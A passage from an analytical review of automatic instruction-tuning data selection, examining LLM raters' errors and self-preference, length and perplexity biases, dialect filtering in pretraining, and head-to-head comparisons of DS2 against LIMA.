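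Different selectors improve different abilities, so a team that picks a selector also picks, perhaps without realising it, what its model will be better at. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares models trained on 10% of the data. The model trained on IFD's selection did better than the one trained on DEITA's on AlpacaEval 2.0, but worse on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

The mechanisms support part of premise 4. Automatic selection is more consistent than human selection, and it replaces thousands of separate judgements with a few settings that a team can publish, test and correct. Each setting therefore has more influence. Moving AlpaGasus's threshold by half a point changes whether nearly 30,000 examples are kept. A consistent rule can also still be biased. AlpaGasus applied the same threshold to every example but kept code examples at only two-thirds of the overall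 rate, so whether automatic selection is less biased depends on which kinds of examples score highly.

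## Errors and preferences of language models used as raters

An LLM rater can give similar examples different scores, even when it follows the same prompt for each. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, give the example of three nearly identical requests to name three uses of artificial intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the answers 4, 3 and 1 out of 5, although all three were sensible lists with items such as facial recognition and natural language processing.

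The requests came from a pool of 300,000 instruction examples. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral rate these examples. The pool combined Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant with Flan v2, a large collection of converted research datasets, and WizardLM, which ChatGPT wrote. The researchers prompted each model for scores from 1 to 10 for rarity, complexity and informativeness, plus an overall score, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 5. Unlike the AlpaGasus prompt, their prompt didn't mention accuracy.

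The prompt also told the models not to cluster their scores around one value. Llama and Mistral still gave mostly 3s, while GPT-4o-mini spread its scores more widely. With so many examples tied, DS2, the selector that Pang and colleagues built on these ratings, chooses between them by taking those least like their neighbours.

### Estimating errors without true scores

DS2 describes a rater's errors with a score transition matrix, a table of probabilities:

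T(i, j) = probability that the rater gives score j to an example whose true score is i

If T(5, 3) is 0.4, for instance, the rater gives a 3 to 40% of the examples that deserve a 5. For a perfect rater, T(i, j) would be 1 when i equals j and 0 otherwise.

Nobody knows the true scores, so DS2 estimates the matrix from how often similar examples get the same score. It turns each example into an embedding, finds its two nearest neighbours, and assumes that all three have the same true score. It therefore treats any disagreement between their ratings as an error.

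The calculation is easiest to follow with only two scores, good and bad. Let p be the share of examples that are truly good, a the chance that the rater calls a good example bad, and b the chance that it calls a bad one good. Then

P(one example rated good) = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

P(two neighbours both rated good) = p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)b²

P(three neighbours all rated good) = p(1 − a)³ + (1 − p)b³

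The researchers can count the three quantities on the left, which leaves three equations for three unknowns. The table shows what they would see for three imaginary raters that each call 45% of examples good. The middle row has p = 0.5, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1.

| Rater | One rated good | Two rated good | Three rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Sometimes wrong | 45% | 32.5% | 25.7% |
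| Scores at random | 45% | 20.3% | 9.1% |

The faster the figures fall from left to right, the more errors the rater makes. The equations have a second solution in which good and bad are swapped, so the method must also assume that the rater is right more often than wrong. The same principle applies to six scores, with more combinations to count. By this estimate, most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were between adjacent scores, while Llama and Mistral made more errors and larger ones.

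### Errors that similar examples share

The method fails when similar examples deserve different scores. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would have similar embeddings, but only the first is correct. Pang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that correctness matters less because their scores also cover rarity and informativeness, and that averaging over the whole pool makes up for some bad matches.

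That reply changes what a "true score" means. DS2 corrected a supposed error by lowering the score for correctly identifying a sentence as French from 5 to 1. It made the same change to the score for an adequate translation of a German sentence about house rules. These corrections make sense only if short, easy tasks deserve low scores, and a team that wants its model to handle such tasks might disagree.

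The method also assumes that a rater's chance of error depends only on the true score, not on the topic or wording. Pang and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for premise 4 because the method detects inconsistent scores but not a consistent bias. For example, if a rater gives a 2 to every good poem, a poem's nearest neighbours are mostly other poems, so their scores agree and DS2 accepts the 2 as correct.

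Outdated knowledge can cause this kind of error. In an example from the paper, a user asks which part of Donald Trump a gunshot injured in 2024, and the response is that he has not been shot. An OpenAI model rated the response 5 out of 5, while a person rated it 1 because the correct answer is the ear. The model had presumably learned from text written before the shooting. If so, it would also tend to favour outdated answers over current ones on other later events. DS2 flagged this example, but it would detect such errors less reliably in a pool with many questions about recent news, because the neighbouring examples would be misrated in the same way.

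### Preference for a model's own writing

Language models wrote much of the instruction data that other language models now rate. In AlpaGasus, for example, one OpenAI model rated text by another. If a rater scores text from its own family of models too highly, the ranking hardly changes when one model wrote the whole pool, because every score rises by about the same amount, though more examples pass a fixed threshold. In a pool that mixes Dolly's human answers with ChatGPT's, an OpenAI rater with this bias would rank the human answers too low.

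Most research on self-preference concerns the judging of finished answers, not the selection of training data. It is hard to measure because a model that scores its own answers highly may simply have written better ones. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by using human scores as a reference. Nine models answered 596 prompts, producing 5,364 answers, and then rated them all on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained people also rated each answer. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, the researchers fitted this equation:

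model's score = a + b × human score + γ (if the rater wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

Some raters may be more lenient or less sensitive than people, and a and b account for this. Self-preference, γ, is the extra credit a rater gives its own answer over an equally good one by an unrelated model.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than they deserved, mainly when rating faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude models also favoured answers from their own families, but Llama and Mistral models didn't. These patterns remained when the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers, and when they replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models.

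The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but a strict selector could magnify them. For example, a pool might contain equal numbers of answers from the rater's family and from people, with the same average quality. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the rater added 0.02 to its family's scores, a selector that kept the top tenth would keep about 13% of the family's answers and 7% of the human ones. The family's share of the data would rise from half to two-thirds.

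Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used pairs of answers instead of scores. A model compared its own answers with another model's, seeing each pair in both orders, and three other models supplied the reference verdicts. Self-preference was the difference between two win rates:

self-preference = share of wins the model gives itself − share of wins the reference models give it

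Chen and colleagues (a separate team from AlpaGasus's) found that comparison with reference models is essential for judging whether a model favours its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B underrated its answers, preferring them 52.3% of the time while the reference models preferred them 54.5% of the time. Without that comparison, the 52.3% would look like slight favouritism.

Smaller models did much worse. Against answers from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 0.5B had a self-preference of 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5 14B had only 2.1. The first figure may have little to do with preference, because a model that small should lose most comparisons with a 70B model, and judging at random would give it far too many wins. The reference is also imperfect. When people judged 100 of the comparisons, their overall win rates were within three points of the reference models', but they agreed with them on only 74 of the pairs.

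Neither study shows how much self-preference affects training data. DS2's results hint at an effect, since 60% to 70% of the examples it selected came from WizardLM, which makes up a third of the pool. An OpenAI model wrote WizardLM's examples, and one of the three raters was also an OpenAI model. But WizardLM may also have scored well because its instructions are deliberately complex and its answers are long, and the raters were prompted to look for complexity and informativeness. Researchers could separate these causes by having people rate a sample from each collection and then applying Spiliopoulou and colleagues' equation.

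Besides changing the mix of examples, a slant in the ratings can carry over to the trained model. Research from 2026 found that the choice of examples alone can pass on a scoring model's leaning.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Llama and Mistral's many 3s might have been accurate if most of the pool was mediocre. Testing whether a rater avoids extreme scores requires examples with known scores at both ends of the scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) used such examples in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, although these were drawings. Clinicians screen for cognitive impairment by asking patients to draw a clock, then score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). The study gave several models 597 of these drawings, about 100 at each score.

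GPT-5 gave the correct score to only 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 and 22% of those that deserved a 5. It gave a 1 to most of the true 0s and a 4 to most of the true 5s. A developer could easily miss this, because 92% of GPT-5's scores were within one point of the correct score. Models from Google and Anthropic showed the same pattern, more severely.

If a rater compresses its scores but keeps them in order, a selector that takes the top 10,000 examples will still choose the same ones. GPT-5 did not keep the clock drawings in order. It gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 of those that deserved a 5, so a selector that kept only drawings with full marks would have kept more that deserved a 4 than a 5. AlpaGasus's threshold was also near the top of the scale, but the results for clock drawings can't show whether ChatGPT made similar errors with text.

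People avoid extreme scores too. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models may have learned the habit from training based on human preferences, in which case automatic rating would inherit a human bias. They did test whether medical language in the prompt was making GPT-5 cautious. When they removed it, accuracy on the true 5s fell from 22% to 5%.

### One answer in several languages

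Comparing a rater's verdicts across languages is another way to check it without human scores, because a correct answer should remain correct in translation. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) asked five models to judge reference answers, all of them correct, from five datasets that each had the same content in several languages. The datasets covered 25 languages in total. This study, too, tested how models judge answers, but verdicts that change with the language would also affect selection from a multilingual pool such as OpenAssistant.

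The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, where 1 means the model always gave the same verdict in every language and 0 means its verdicts agreed no more often than they would by chance. They conclude that the models are not yet reliable for multilingual evaluation.

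Kappa can be low even for a good rater when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On a set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. The kappa formula implies that its verdicts on the same answer in two languages matched about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3's results on school maths are more worrying. It accepted only 64% of the correct answers, with a kappa of 0.10, and its verdicts in two languages matched about 59% of the time, compared with 54% expected by chance.

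Consistency with the English verdicts was generally higher for European languages such as Spanish and German than for languages with less training text, such as Telugu. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was a model built for multilingual use. The kappa figures don't show whether correct answers get lower scores in Telugu than in English, which is what matters for a training set because lower scores would reduce Telugu's keep rate. Scores can be noisier in one language without being lower on average.

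### Searching for unlisted biases

The studies above looked for biases that researchers already suspected. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, tried to automate the search for others. Their system starts with seven known biases and pairs of answers in which one is better. It then works in four steps:

1. A large model rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it appeals to one of the known biases, without making it correct.
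2. The rater chooses between the two answers and explains its choice.
3. When the rater chooses wrongly, the system asks it to explain its reasoning further. The large model reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest, and merges any duplicates.
4. The large model tests each new bias by rewriting the wrong answers in a second dataset, JudgeBench, to appeal to it. If the rater then makes more errors than it did on the original answers, the bias joins the list.

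The system listed between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small raters in at most four rounds. These included preferring new or unusual information even when it didn't improve the answer, and preferring answers that repeat the source word for word over equally correct ones that don't. Rewriting the wrong answers in JudgeBench to appeal to the listed biases raised the raters' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. Error rates rose most in maths, where the raters had originally done best.

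The counts of biases are probably too high. Any increase in errors was enough to put a bias on the list, but with about 620 pairs, an error rate near 45% has a standard error of two percentage points, so a small increase could be chance. Length also explains part of the effect. On another dataset, rewriting raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length. Cutting an answer also removes some of its content, so this test can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

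The researchers then used ten of the biases to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. Five strong models had error rates averaging 25.9 percentage points higher on it than on the original. GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time, more often than random guessing would be, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 was wrong 20.4% of the time. Lai and colleagues kept only pairs that another model had already judged wrongly, so these error rates are not typical. But they show that capable raters can differ greatly in how often they are misled by a wrong answer.

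Most of the raters in this section are small or old by the standards of late 2026. BiasScope found fewer biases in the larger Qwen2.5 models, and Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in them. Newer models may therefore do better on both, although GPT-5 still clearly avoided extreme scores.

### What the corrections achieve

Several of these studies also tested a remedy. The table gives at least one result from each and shows whether the test involved training data.

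| Remedy | What the models rated | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS2's correction, GPT-4o-mini as rater | Training data | Tuned model's average benchmark score | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| DS2's correction, Llama as rater | Training data | Tuned model's average benchmark score | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| DS2's correction, Mistral as rater | Training data | Tuned model's average benchmark score | 60.7 | 61.1 |
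| Rewriting both answers in one style (Llama 3.1 8B) | Answers | Self-preference, in points | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Training the rater on answers that appeal to its biases (Mistral 7B) | Answers | Error rate | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Showing the rater 30 scored examples (GPT-5) | Clock drawings | True 5s scored correctly | 22% | 52% |
| Asking for an explanation with the score (GPT-4o) | Answers in 11 languages | Kappa | 0.25 | 0.32 |

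DS2's correction is the only one of these that its developers tested on training data. It uses the transition matrix to estimate how many examples with each score were misrated. If it estimates that 300 of the 1,000 examples rated 5 were misrated, it takes the 300 whose scores agree least with their neighbours' and gives them new scores based on their neighbours' scores. Because 3 is the most common score, this tends to pull high scores down towards 3. Pang and colleagues limited the number of changes to reduce this effect, but the correction still made the bunching worse, with more 3s and fewer high scores than in the original ratings.

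The improvement with GPT-4o-mini also depends heavily on one of the five benchmarks in the average, a set of 200 school maths problems. The score on that set rose from 62.0% to 67.5%, or 11 more correct answers, which accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 points gained. Repeating the comparison with three raters, three selection methods and two models to tune gives better evidence. The correction raised the average in 15 of the 18 cases, lowered it in two and left one unchanged, for a mean gain of about 0.7 points, so it probably helps a little.

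None of these results shows that the selected data became less biased. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same correction to the same pool in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, and they describe the corrected scores as estimates rather than verified judgements of quality. They also used GPT-4o-mini to combine and rewrite examples that had scored 0 to 2. Models tuned on the rewritten examples did better on average than models tuned on the whole pool. The low-scoring examples may have contained useful material, although GPT-4o-mini's rewriting could account for much of the gain.

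Rewriting answers in one style to reduce self-preference could also work for training data. A team could rate a rewritten copy of each example and then train on the original. This would require an extra model call per example. The copies would all have the style of the model that rewrote them, so a rater from that model's family might favour them all, but this would matter less than favouring only some, because every example would get a similar boost.

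### Mixing raters

Combining raters from different companies to cancel out their individual biases did not clearly improve on using one rater in a test by Pang and colleagues. They kept the examples that any of their three raters had scored 5 and filled the remaining places with examples that all three had scored 4. A model tuned on this set averaged 58.2, compared with 58.1, 58.1 and 58.7 for models tuned on data selected by a single rater's uncorrected scores. The selection rule may explain this. It keeps any example that one rater wrongly scores 5, regardless of the other two scores, so the set collects every rater's mistakes.

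A majority vote should work better than a single rater, since one rater's mistake affects the result only if another rater makes it too. Fu and Liu combined three models this way and compared the vote's consistency across languages with each model's. The vote was more consistent than the worst model in nearly every test, but more consistent than the best in only two out of ten. Voting is therefore a safeguard when a team doesn't know which rater to trust, though a team that does know may do better with that rater alone.

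As with human selectors, combining several raters doesn't remove a bias they all share. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some learn from one another's output, so shared biases are likely. BiasScope offers some evidence of them. Lai and colleagues first found the ten biases behind JudgeBench-Pro in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but answers written to appeal to those biases also misled much larger models from other companies.

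Even self-preference may not cancel out completely. Suppose a panel has three raters from different families, and each adds 0.3 points to text from its own family. The panel's average score then rises by 0.1 points for text from any of the three families, but doesn't change for human writing. Mixing the raters would remove any advantage of one of these families over another, but leave a small preference for machine-written text over human writing.

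Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a mixed panel when no human scores are available. When some are available, they suggest estimating each rater's self-preference and family preference and subtracting them from its scores. This would also correct the advantage over human writing, but it treats human scores as the standard. If the people who gave those scores trusted confident answers too much, as Hosking and colleagues' workers did, the corrected scores could contain the same mistake.

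## What length, loss, similarity and classifier scores favour

A team can select examples without relying on a language model's ratings by scoring them on a directly measurable property, such as length. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They compared this model with others tuned separately on LIMA, all of Alpaca, and the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had rated highest for AlpaGasus.

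GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 1,030 prompts from five test sets, seeing each pair in both orders. The model tuned on long responses won 46.3% of comparisons with the LIMA model on average and lost 28.3%. It also beat the AlpaGasus and full-Alpaca models, and Google's PaLM 2 preferred it when used as the judge. With the larger Llama 2 13B, tuning on LIMA produced a better model than tuning on the long responses.

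Most of the 1,000 longest examples had received only 3.5 from ChatGPT, one point below the AlpaGasus threshold, so the two automatic methods selected almost entirely different examples from the same pool. The mix of tasks probably differed too. Requests to correct a sentence, translate a phrase or label a review as positive have short answers, which cannot rank among the longest 1,000 of 52,002, however good they are. A length rule selects essays, stories and travel itineraries instead.

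Selecting by length also works better in some pools than in others. With PaLM 2 as judge, the longest 1,000 Alpaca examples beat a random 1,000 in 72.1% of comparisons and lost in 9.9%. In the WizardLM pool, the figures were 39.7% and 31.2%. ChatGPT wrote WizardLM's answers to deliberately complex instructions, so a random example from that pool is probably already detailed.

### Whether the judge rewards length

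A model tuned on long responses writes long answers, and GPT-4 may prefer long answers whatever they contain. Zhao and colleagues reply that LIMA's training examples are more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest in Alpaca, yet models trained on the two sets wrote answers of similar length. If length decided the result, the model trained on LIMA should not have lost to the one trained on the Alpaca examples.

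But the judge never sees the training examples, so only the second half of this reply is relevant to the concern. The answers were not always similar in length. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model tuned | Win rate with longest Alpaca | Win rate with LIMA | Answer length compared with the LIMA model |
|---|---|---|---|
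| Llama 2 7B | 3.16% | 2.74% | 33% longer |
| Mistral 7B | 7.13% | 6.76% | 22% shorter |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.80% | 5.64% | 1% longer |

The Mistral result supports the reply, because the shorter answers scored slightly higher. With Llama 2 7B, length could explain the whole difference. With Llama 2 13B, where the answers were about equally long, LIMA scored higher. All three gaps are smaller than one percentage point, so none of them is strong evidence.

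The researchers also tried to equalise the lengths. In one test, they stopped the AlpaGasus and full-Alpaca models from ending an answer before the 150th token. Both judges still preferred the model tuned on long responses, but forcing a model to continue after it has finished probably adds padding, which a judge would mark down. In a fairer test, using Mistral, they asked the AlpaGasus model for a set number of paragraphs and the model tuned on long responses for as few words as possible. The answers then averaged 143 and 158 tokens, and the judges still preferred the second model. Neither test included LIMA.

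People also preferred the model tuned on long responses to the full-Alpaca model, in 71% of 425 judgements on 100 prompts. They were told to ignore length, though people may find that hard. On four multiple-choice tests, which need no judge, tuning Llama 2 7B on LIMA raised its average score by 2.8 points, compared with about one point for the longest Alpaca examples.

Selecting for length probably does improve a model's answers when the pool contains many terse ones, but it doesn't support premise 4 well. Hosking and colleagues found that human raters also prefer longer responses, so selecting by length applies a human preference more strictly than any person would.

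A team can limit the damage by taking the longest examples within each source instead of the longest overall. Zhao and colleagues tried this on OpenHermes, a pool of about a million examples from many sources. MT-Bench scores rose slightly, from 4.18 to 4.31 for Llama 2 7B and from 6.83 to 6.97 for Mistral. The method needs a record of where each example came from, which Alpaca doesn't have.

### Why perplexity and IFD choose different sources

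Loss-based scores can also favour one source over another. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* counts how many examples each method selected from each source in a pool of 5.8 million. Selecting for the highest perplexity took too much from Flan, a collection of converted research datasets, while selecting for the highest IFD scores took too much from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared. One sentence in the paper swaps the two sources, but the chart caption gives them as described here, and the test results are consistent with the caption. The model trained on the high-IFD examples did well on general chat, which training on ChatGPT's answers tends to improve, while the model trained on the high-perplexity examples did very badly.

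Response length may explain much of this. Suppose an instruction makes the first 20 tokens of a response easier to predict, cutting the loss on each from 4 to 2. After that, the response itself gives enough context, so every further token has a loss of 1 with or without the instruction. The table compares a short response with a long one.

| | 25 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss without the instruction | 3.40 | 1.12 |
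| Average loss with the instruction | 1.80 | 1.04 |
| IFD score | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The instruction helps equally in both cases, but the long response dilutes its effect. With the instruction, the short response has the higher loss and therefore the higher perplexity, so a perplexity selector would keep it, while an IFD selector would keep the long one. Many Flan answers are a word or a phrase, while ChatGPT usually writes several paragraphs. On this account, although neither formula has a term for length, both scores partly measure it, with perplexity favouring short responses and IFD favouring long ones.

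The slant greatly affected the models' performance. When each method selected 326,000 examples, the IFD model scored 17.0 on SQuAD, the reading comprehension test, while a model trained on a random selection balanced across sources scored 87.9. The IFD model may still have understood what it read, because SQuAD compares the wording of an answer with a short reference. In pilot experiments, the researchers had found that models often gave the right answer too wordily to score well. But a developer who needs short answers would find the IFD model much worse.

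A larger pool can strengthen a selector's slant. ShareGPT supplies about 100,000 of the 5.8 million examples, or 1.7%. The researchers also tested a random sample of 200,000 examples from this pool, which would contain about 3,400 from ShareGPT. A selector choosing 10,000 examples from the sample would have to take at least 6,600 from other sources, but from the full pool it could take all 10,000 from ShareGPT. This may be one reason the IFD models' average score fell from 38.7 to 35.8 when the pool grew, although a larger pool also contains more good examples.

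The same thing happens with weaker preferences. In the earlier self-preference example, a small bonus for text from the rater's own family raised that family's share from half to two-thirds when the selector kept the top tenth. If the selector kept only one example in 600, roughly the rate for choosing 10,000 from 5.8 million, the share would rise to 79%. A bias that looks tolerable in a small trial can therefore be much worse in production.

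### Topics and languages missing from the query set

Similarity scores favour examples that resemble the query set, so the kind of data they favour changes with that set. This works well for a team that knows exactly what it wants, but examples of anything the team forgot to include score low.

Query sets are often small, so they can easily miss a topic. Suppose a team draws 50 real user requests at random to serve as queries, and 1% of users ask about farming. There is a 61% chance that none of the 50 requests is about farming, which would leave the selector with no farming query to match examples against. If one request is about farming, the topic makes up 2% of the queries, twice its true share. The team would need about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one about farming. A random draw of 10,000 examples from a pool with 1% farming examples would contain about 100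 of them, even if nobody had thought to include the topic.

Selection can drop languages in the same way. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selecting data with the Arena Hard queries lowered the score not only on SQuAD but also on TyDiQA, a reading test in several languages, where it fell from 72.1 to 49.4. A balanced random selection scored 68.8 on TyDiQA. Multilingual examples were available to select, since about 4% of the pool came from Aya, a multilingual collection.

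The format of the answers may account for most of the loss, so the loss isn't clear evidence that the selector had dropped the other languages. SQuAD is in English, and its score fell by about as much. Both tests ask for a short answer from a passage, while hard chat prompts call for long answers. Another experiment in the paper also suggests that format matters. Matching examples on their responses alone gave better models than matching on their prompts alone, even though some responses were just the letter of a multiple-choice option.

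Including a language in the query set doesn't guarantee that RDS+ will select examples in that language. The TyDiQA query set has nine examples, one for each language. When RDS+ selects for TyDiQA alone, it goes through the queries in turn and picks about 1,100 of the 10,000 examples for each. When it selects for seven tasks at once, it alternates only between tasks. Within TyDiQA's share, it ranks examples by their best match with any of the nine queries, so languages with closer matches in the pool can displace the others. Selecting query by query also has a drawback. If the pool contains no Telugu, RDS+ still picks about 1,100 examples for the Telugu query, using the nearest text in other languages.

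People can at least see a query set's bias before using it. A few readers could go through 300 queries in an afternoon and notice that none was in Spanish, but nobody could tell from the IFD formula that it would favour ShareGPT.

### Filters and African American Language

The best evidence that automatic filters disadvantage a group of people comes from pretraining. Developers of language models start with billions of web pages and use these filters to discard most of them. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared how the filters treat African American Language and White Mainstream English, the variety common in schools and news reports. African American Language is a variety of English that many African Americans use. It has its own consistent grammar, including a rule that lets speakers leave out "is" in sentences like "he running".

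Their 16 filters included detectors of English and of toxic language, and several kinds of quality filter. A typical quality filter is a small classifier trained to distinguish a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web text. It scores new pages by their resemblance to the trusted source. Other filters use methods also used to select instruction data, such as perplexity or a language model prompted to rate quality.

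The researchers took web pages that an existing dialect classifier had labelled as one variety or the other with a probability of at least 0.8. They standardised each filter's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then compared the two groups' averages. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave White Mainstream English the higher average, so they were more likely to keep it. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as their trusted source, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains mostly White Mainstream English.

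This comparison has two weaknesses. The pages in White Mainstream English were about 50% longer on average, so a filter could have been responding to length or subject instead of dialect. The labels are also unreliable. When three speakers of African American Language read a sample of pages from C4, another web collection, they found features of the dialect in only 31% of those with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or names of rappers. If the pages in the filter test were similar, some filters may have scored them low because they were junk.

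The second experiment used more reliable examples of African American Language: transcripts of conversations, song lyrics and tweets. Eleven filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets. This is mildly reassuring about everyday speech, but the experiment included no matching conversations in White Mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally.

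### What happens to the share of the dialect

Deas and colleagues also measured how much African American Language remains in 12 collections of pretraining text. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, the classifier detected it in 0.0009% of documents. In RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, the reported share is 0.18%, although the counts printed beside it give 0.39%. Either figure is at least 200 times the share in FineWeb-Edu, but the collections also differ in their sources, dates and sizes, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to filtering.

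C4 allows a cleaner comparison, because it exists with and without one particular filter, a list of blocked words that removes any page containing one of them. The published counts are enough to calculate keep rates:

| | Before the filter | After the filter | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 92% |
| Labelled African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 63% |

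The ratio of the two rates is 0.68, almost the same as the ratio for coding examples in AlpaGasus. Both rates here describe the same pool, before and after filtering, so the filter must have caused the change, though some of the labels will be wrong. The word list also changed the mix of features within the dialect. Leaving out "is" or "are" was the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards. Since such features vary with region and class, the filter may have removed some speakers' writing more than others'.

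Some of the removed pages were not worth keeping. The three readers judged fewer of the remaining pages to be stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to write, although they seldom agreed on which ones. They also thought that about half of the remaining texts with features of the dialect were probably written by people who don't speak it or generated by software. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Keeping more pages would therefore not necessarily represent its speakers better.

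### From web pages to instruction data

All of this dialect evidence concerns pretraining, and it may not carry over to instruction tuning. Unlike a web page, an instruction example has a request and a response, and the right dialect for each may differ. Deas and colleagues cite Finch and colleagues (2025), who found that African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. A model for these users needs to understand requests in African American Language but may not need to write it. Filtering out responses in African American Language might therefore do little harm, but if requests in it were removed, the model would have fewer examples to learn from.

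There is some evidence that instruction data is scored unevenly across subjects, though it doesn't cover dialects. For *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) assembled 24 million examples for models that read images as well as text, and had language models rate every exchange from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Mathematics scored lower than other categories on all four, so a uniform threshold would have reduced its share. Part of the reason is that, for one quality, the models were told to rate how far a question depended on seeing the image, and to give the lowest score to abstract concepts and general knowledge. Removing low-scoring examples generally didn't improve the trained models, and the researchers got their best results by keeping the full range.

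Wiedmann and colleagues also cite Pouget and colleagues (2024), who studied image collections from the web. Keeping only images with English text improved scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries, but made models worse for under-represented socioeconomic groups. A team that used only those benchmarks would have judged the filter a success.

Such checks were rare for selectors of instruction data at least until 2024, when Qin and colleagues surveyed the field. They left out fairness, partly because fairness research defines quality and diversity by characteristics such as gender, race, religion and age. Those definitions don't fit the categories used for selection. They call selecting less biased data a promising direction for future work.

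Qin and colleagues suggest that existing quality scorers could at least screen out hateful or racist content, since developers have already trained those models on human preferences. This would address how a group is portrayed in a dataset, but not whether the group's own writing stays in it. The two aims can conflict, because toxicity detectors were among the filters that gave African American Language lower scores. A team that used one to make its data fairer could remove the writing of the people it meant to protect.

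A direct test on instruction data would be fairly simple. Speakers of African American Language could rewrite a few thousand requests from an existing pool in their own words, leaving the responses unchanged. Researchers could run a selector on both versions and compare how many examples it keeps from each. A rule based on response length would give identical results because it doesn't use the request. IFD, similarity to a query set and LLM raters all do, so any of them could score the two versions differently.

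## Head-to-head tests of human, automatic and random selection

Premise 4 claims that automatic selection is less biased than human selection. One way to test this is to train one model on data selected by people and another on data selected by a program. Researchers have run this comparison for two of the selectors already described, DS2 and RDS+, and in both cases they report that the model trained on the program's selection performed better.

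### DS2 against LIMA

Pang and colleagues used DS2 to select 1,000 examples from their pool of 300,000, the same number as in LIMA. They made one set with each of their three raters, then tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on LIMA and on each DS2 set. One of their five tests, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception.

| Test | LIMA | DS2, GPT-4o-mini as rater | DS2, Mistral as rater | DS2, Llama as rater |
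|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.1 | 29.1 | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| School maths | 59.5 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| BBH | 57.2 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 56.7 |
| TyDiQA | 38.3 | 60.5 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Average | 50.2 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 49.3 |
| Average without TyDiQA | 53.2 | 53.4 | 48.5 | 45.8 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, DS2 beat LIMA by 4.6 points, and almost all of that lead came from TyDiQA, a multilingual reading test. Without TyDiQA, the two sets scored about the same, and the sets chosen with the other raters scored well below LIMA. On Mistral 7B, all four averages without TyDiQA fell between 46.5 and 47.0.

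The gain on TyDiQA probably comes more from the pool than from the selector. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.3 before tuning and 61.1 after tuning on 10,000 random examples from the same pool, about the same as with DS2's choices. The pool includes OpenAssistant, which has messages in 35 languages, while LIMA came mainly from English-language websites. But the format of the answers may matter more than the language. TyDiQA's scoring favours short answers, so a model that has learned to write long ones from LIMA scores lower. When Pang and colleagues tuned the model on the pool's 10,000 longest examples, it scored only 23.0. Those examples may also have covered fewer languages, so counting the languages in each set would help to separate the two explanations.

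The average also doesn't show that the TruthfulQA score fell from 33.5 for the untuned model to 4.4 after tuning on the set chosen with Llama's ratings. The tuned model may have avoided answering, which would bring its score close to zero because the score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

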